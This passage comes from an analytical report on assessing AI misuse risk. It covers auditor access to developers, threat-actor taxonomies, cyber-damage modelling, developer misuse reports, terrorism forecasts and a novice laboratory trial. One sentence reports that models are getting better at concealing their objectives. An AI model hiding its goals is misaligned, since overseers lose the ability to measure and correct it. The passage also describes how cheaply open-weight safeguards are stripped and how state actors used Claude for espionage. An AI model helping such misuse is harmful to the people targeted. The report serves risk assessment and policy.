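The list of tests would be the most useful for estimating likelihood, because it would replace eight publicised decisions with a complete count. The logs would be the most useful for measuring danger. Stelling and colleagues also want companies to publish records of changes to their policies, since outsiders can't otherwise tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment.

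Anthropic has begun to allow this kind of access. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. According to Tech Trenches, METR's staff were there from 12 August to 29 October, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Some secrecy is reasonable, because training methods are valuable and details of how the company protects its models could help thieves. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

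Even a good auditor would miss some things. Records can't show the result of a test that nobody ran or a decision that managers haven't made yet. Anthropic warns investors that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. An auditor who relies on the company's tests would have the same problem.

The race model is a reason to be careful about who receives the results. Publishing exactly how capable each company's unreleased model is could make companies in a close race more reckless. Telling a regulator that a model failed a test, and that employees are using it anyway, carries much less of that risk. But the auditor needs permission to tell the regulator, and a contract that lets the company decide what the auditor may disclose could keep D hidden even after the auditor has found it.

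## Assessing people and groups who might misuse AI

Misuse actors are mostly unknown, and many of them may act in the same month, whereas a developer is a known company making one decision at a time. The developer's courses of action competed with one another, so their probabilities had to add up to 100%. But one gang can run a fraud while another breaks into a hospital's network, and neither makes the other less likely. For a whole population of actors, the testing institute therefore has to estimate a rate for each course of action, such as the number of cases a year. When it studies a single actor, it can treat the courses as competing again.

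### Sorting the actors

In 2024 researchers at RAND divided cyber operations into five levels of *operational capacity* (OC).

| Level | Kind of operation |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals |
| OC3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies and similar institutions |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

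Each level describes an operation, so one organisation can run operations at different levels. An intelligence agency may run an OC4 operation against an ordinary target and reserve OC5 operations for the few targets it wants most. To assign a level, the analyst therefore has to judge how much the actor cares about the target.

AI makes it harder to judge an attacker's skill from the attack. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) describes university students in Hunan who used Anthropic's Claude models to attack government and company networks in three regions, and who obtained citizens' data from a government agency in Southeast Asia. An investigator who saw only the intrusions might have taken them for professionals. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that orchestration, meaning how actors coordinate AI systems through an attack,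 now separates high-risk from low-risk actors, and technical skill no longer does. Analysts should therefore sort actors by what they can do with the AI available to them, and sort them again when better models come out.

A single scale also hides differences between actors on the same level. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes instead: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. A single scale might put a lone biologist with no money on the same level as a well-funded criminal gang without a biologist, but a model that explained laboratory technique would help the gang far more.

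Zhang wants developers to write down such a profile before they test a model, much as medical researchers specify their analysis before a trial. Otherwise a reassuring result is hard to interpret. For example, if a model barely helps experts who try it for an afternoon, developers still don't know what a beginner could do with it in six months.

According to Zhang, developers routinely leave these assumptions implicit, inconsistent or without evidence. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. An outside reader can't tell from that phrase alone how many scientists such a programme has, how much it can spend or how long it can wait. Zhang's paper is a master's project that covers only cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, so the attributes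 may need changing for fraud or propaganda.

The six attributes describe capability, not motive, so a profile built from them could fit a vaccine researcher as well as a poisoner. Motive matters to the ranking because it affects how much harm an actor would accept. The table draws partly on CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian.

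| Motive | Typical actors | What tends to limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Criminals, spyware vendors | Victims have to be able to pay, and police attention is bad for business |
| State advantage | Intelligence services, their contractors and proxies | Stronger states may retaliate |
| A political cause | Most terrorist groups | Supporters might object, or be among the victims |
| Destruction itself | Some cults and nihilistic extremists | Mostly their own incompetence |

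Actors in the last row are probably the rarest, but they are the most likely to want a mass-casualty attack. An analyst who profiled only the typical terrorist group would miss them.

### Whether a use is possible, effective and real

Once the institute has an actor in mind, it has to judge whether a particular AI system would help that actor carry out a particular harmful task. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) splits this judgement into three stages. The first is plausibility (whether the system can do the task even once), the second is performance (how well the system does it), and the third is observed use (whether anyone uses the system for it in practice).

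Before the first stage, somebody has to choose which harmful uses to examine. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts, studying past incidents and reading existing lists of risks, but they acknowledge that the assessment can cover only uses somebody has thought of.

Testers usually assess whether a misuse is plausible by playing the part of a malicious user. They can count it as plausible even if the system doesn't complete the harmful task, as long as it can do something close and a little extra training or better tools might let it do the rest. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because somebody may later find a better way of asking. A company's own testers know the model best, but they may play down a problem if they think the company wants to ship. Outside testers are more independent, but a nondisclosure agreement may stop them from reporting what they found.

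At the performance stage, researchers compare what the actor could do with the system to what they could do without it. A chatbot that repeats the first page of a search engine's results adds almost nothing to the actor's abilities. To assess observed use, researchers rely on developers' monitoring, journalism and incident databases, all of which miss people who hide their activity well.

Sorting evidence by stage prevents some common mistakes. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that on 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office said four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. This is strong evidence of plausibility. But nobody carried out the plans, and the result alone doesn't show that they were better than an attacker could have made without help.

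The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure performance more broadly, using almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist cases. About a third of the responses from 27 leading models would have given an attacker usable help, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026). Open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request. The testers had to decide what counted as usable, and each request was a separate conversation, so the test didn't measure what a persistent user could get from a long one.

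The stages don't always come in order. People may use a system that doesn't help them because it is new or because everyone else uses it. They may ignore one that would help if their old methods are good enough. Goldstein and Sastry treat usefulness as a guide to how likely bad actors are to use a system. This is reasonable for criminals seeking profit, but less so for a terrorist group that distrusts anything untried.

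### Putting numbers on one kind of attack

Researchers at SaferAI and other organisations went further and tried to estimate yearly damage. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they worked with four cybersecurity experts to choose nine scenarios, including ransomware from an OC3 group and disruption of infrastructure by an OC4 one. They modelled the damage in each scenario as

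number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

The figures below are invented, but they show how the calculation works for a ransomware scenario. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack this way | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% | 1.4 |
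| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | 1.1 |
| Damage per year | $200 million | $554 million | 2.8 |

The damage nearly triples even though no factor rises by more than half. An institute that tested only whether AI raises the chance of success would find the 1.4-fold rise and miss most of the increase in damage.

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. Suppose the 5% comes from three steps that succeed 50%, 40% and 25% of the time. If AI raises only the last one, from 25% to 35%, the whole attack succeeds 7% of the time. A defence that brought that step back to 25% would cut the yearly damage from $554 million to $396 million, even if attackers kept all their other gains.

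To fill in the real model, the researchers first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate each scenario with little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change as models scored higher on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. Nine human experts did this for one scenario. Language models playing the part of experts also made estimates, so the researchers could cover the other scenarios. A simulation drew values from the resulting ranges many times to produce a spread of possible damage for each scenario.

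The results suggested that the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. They didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the other way round. All four factors contributed, so AI seemed to increase both the quantity and the quality of attacks.

The researchers sensibly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The simulated experts were close to the human ones on probabilities, but often gave much lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers. Since most of the scenarios rely on simulated experts, the model may underestimate the increase. The estimated damage also stops rising once AI can reliably do every task in both tests, because a better AI would get the same score, regardless of what happens in the real world.

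### What developers have caught

Developers' reports on misuse are the best public evidence of what actors have done, and Anthropic's are unusually detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. The aim in all three cases seems to have been money.

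Three months later Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had got into a few. By its estimate, AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Claude overstated some findings, so the attackers had to check its work. The campaign showed that a state would use a foreign company's public product for spying, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

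The banned accounts are slightly more informative about frequency. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that 67.3% of the 832 accounts, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic banned the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week at one company. But the number of accounts can be far higher than the number of actors. In a separate case, unwire.hk reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used 5,380 fake accounts in ten days to pass its own customers' requests to Claude. The count of banned accounts also leaves out undetected misuse, so it could instead understate the number of actors.

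Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. The company says the cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose the most notable and novel ones, so the number of cases in each category is not a reliable guide to which categories are more common.

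The cases are more useful as evidence of aims:

- A Russian-speaking espionage group automated nearly all of an operation against Ukraine, European governments and makers of drones. Its methods matched those of a group that outsiders call Midnight Blizzard.
- A consultant in Bamako built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic believes he had links to the state security service.
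- A unit in northern Yemen worked on three weapons programmes. It tested a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it produced a working weapon.

The system in Mali ran on a local model, so closing the consultant's account didn't shut it down. This is an early example of harm that a developer can detect but can't reverse.

The biological cases show how hard it can be to infer an aim. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026) counts five cases that could have supported biological weapons. The people involved were working scientists, and the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic couldn't tell which purpose they had and stopped them because allowing a weapons project to continue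 could do so much harm. That may have been the right decision, but anywhere from none to all five of the cases could have been real weapons projects.

Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This might be because of better safeguards or because the public couldn't use those models for most of the period, so it isn't yet proof that the safeguards work.

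All these records come from a developer monitoring its own service, so somebody who downloads an open-weight model leaves no trace in them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company finds leads through its own tools and staff, partners and public sources, so those leads depend on where it looks as well as on what people do.

### Common harms and catastrophic ones

With so many actors, every common course of action is practically certain to happen at least once a year, so the probability of at least one case is useless for ranking them. The number of cases is a better way to rank them. The table gives rough judgements for a government that wants to protect its public.

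| Course | Evidence so far | Cases expected in a year | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and extortion | Repeated cases | Very many | Large total losses, spread over many victims |
| Intrusion and data theft | Hundreds of banned accounts at one developer | Very many | Severe, if it disables essential services |
| Propaganda | Repeated cases, with unclear effects | Very many | Hard to measure |
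| Shooting or bombing planned with AI help | Some reported cases | A few or more | Hundreds of deaths |
| Mass-casualty biological attack | No known case | Almost certainly none | Millions of deaths |

Fraud and intrusion are the most likely courses, and a biological attack is the most dangerous, but the expected losses from each may be closer than their frequencies suggest. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert judgement and reference classes in a simple model. In this model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI increases the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. This adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion.

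These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The expected loss also approaches the total cost of cybercrime, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives as hundreds of billions of dollars a year, only some of it due to AI. But the starting figure of 0.15% is one such epidemic about every 670 years, and the historical record is too short to confirm it. If the increase were a tenth as large, the extra loss would fall to about $10 billion.

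A plan built around only the most likely and most dangerous courses of action could easily neglect ordinary shootings and bombings, which fall between the two. Breaking Defense (2026) criticizes AI companies for this neglect and urges them to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The Government Accountability Office's tests support the criticism, since the plans it obtained included bombings and strikes on the electrical grid.

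### A pre-mortem for the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026), published by the Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first attack may occur.

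Interviewed for the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), team member Stephen Casper defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The team borrowed these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. A cyberattack that kills nobody could meet them, so a high probability of a "major event" does not imply a high probability of a pandemic.

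Casper expects the first such event to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. The developer of a closed model controls all access to it and can keep dangerous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor requests and answers, and ban suspicious users. Casper thinks these layers work very well together, though not perfectly, and that the danger comes from companies that don't use all of them.

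The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its users or cut off their access. Casper estimates that removing a model's safeguards or improving its harmful abilities costs hundreds of dollars, or a few thousand at most. Many users don't need to do this themselves, because models without safeguards are already easy to find. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 of them on Hugging Face, and eleven months later he put the number at 15,000. These counts don't show how many of the models are capable enough to be dangerous, or who downloads them.

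The timing of the threat depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the gap is about six months, so he expected an open model with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year, which would give defenders until mid-2027. Casper is less sure about biological and chemical attacks, because researchers publish less about them and no major incident has happened.

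Casper's argument is persuasive about where the barriers are lowest, but actors don't always take the easiest route. According to Homeland Security Newswire, 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram said in interviews that they had used major commercial systems. The Government Accountability Office also got its plans from well-known closed products. One explanation is that companies guard against biological requests much more carefully than against questions about conventional attacks. If so, Casper's argument applies best to biological attacks.

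Casper's prediction has the merit of being testable, since it would be wrong if the first major attacker used a closed model with every recommended safeguard. But predictions about how an attack will happen can't be scored until one does, and the institute would need a separate forecast of when that will be.

### The sceptics' case

Many terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change terrorism much soon. CSIS argues that most terrorist groups are conservative because a failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose members to the police. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. AI can organise information, but it can't give a group nerve, trust between members or practical experience, and many attacks fail because the attackers lack these. A biological attack would also need materials, a laboratory and hands-on skill. Byman and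 Subrahmanian therefore expect lower-level actors to become modestly more competent, without a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks.

After September 11, American leaders feared that terrorists would soon use weapons of mass destruction. Over the next two decades, terrorists produced only crude weapons of low lethality, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. The article warns that AI and synthetic biology may end that pattern.

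The Islamic State is a good test of the sceptics' view, since it has adopted other technologies with some success. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke say that violent groups adopt technology in four phases. Early experiments go badly, repeated attempts improve the method, effective use rises sharply, and governments then respond. Progress can also reverse, as it did when the Islamic State's vehicle bombs became less effective towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died.

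The group still seems to be at an early stage of using AI. Its supporters started making propaganda images with AI around 2023. In 2024 an AI-generated news bulletin set off an argument about whether believers could use such tools, and supporters later blurred the presenter's face to avoid breaking a religious rule. In June 2025 the magazine of its Afghan branch called AI a personal religious duty, then withdrew the claim. The magazine's advice was shallow. For example, it suggested asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business.

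However, Broekaert and Clarke relied largely on what the group and its supporters put online, and people who use AI to plan attacks have good reason to keep that secret. In the Boko Haram interviews, former fighters said members had used AI since 2023 to study failed attacks, develop tactics and improve their security. Former fighters may exaggerate, and one group can't represent all the others. Still, an analyst who had read only propaganda would have missed these uses and concluded that terrorists use AI mainly for propaganda.

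The sceptical works also overlap. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* describes many feared uses as hypothetical, and CSIS quotes its wording, so although the two agree, they are not independent findings.

More importantly, a claim about typical groups is weak evidence about the rarest ones. Suppose there are 200 groups and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of attempting a mass-casualty attack. A sceptic would be right about nearly every group, but if the groups acted independently, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be about 18%. CSIS accepts part of this point, naming nihilistic individuals and cults as the bigger danger. It notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and sought biological weapons.

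Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately worsens likelier ones, such as propaganda and ordinary planning. This fits the two rankings well. They add that small gains can accumulate. An institute could accept this and still spend most of its effort on fraud and intrusion, with a smaller programme for biological attacks.

### Novices in a laboratory

The right budget for that smaller programme depends on whether AI helps untrained people do practical biology. Written tests suggested that it might. Zhang reports that in August 2025 OpenAI found its open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

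The research group Active Site tested 153 novices on real laboratory work that same summer and published the results in 2026. It randomly assigned them to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted a series of tasks that resembled parts of the work needed to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference.

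The trial is better evidence than a written test because participants had to do the physical work. It also bears on the bioterrorism model, which assumed an increase of ten percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about ten points lower with AI to about seven points higher, so a ten-point increase looks unlikely for the models and novices in the trial.

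Active Site's trial doesn't settle much about later models, since it used models from mid-2025. It also gave participants a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. On the other hand, a determined attacker might practise for years, while the trial lasted weeks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If 6% of novices succeed without help, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled the rate. A trial of that size would be slow and expensive, and the best time to run it would be before a developer published the weights of a much more capable model.
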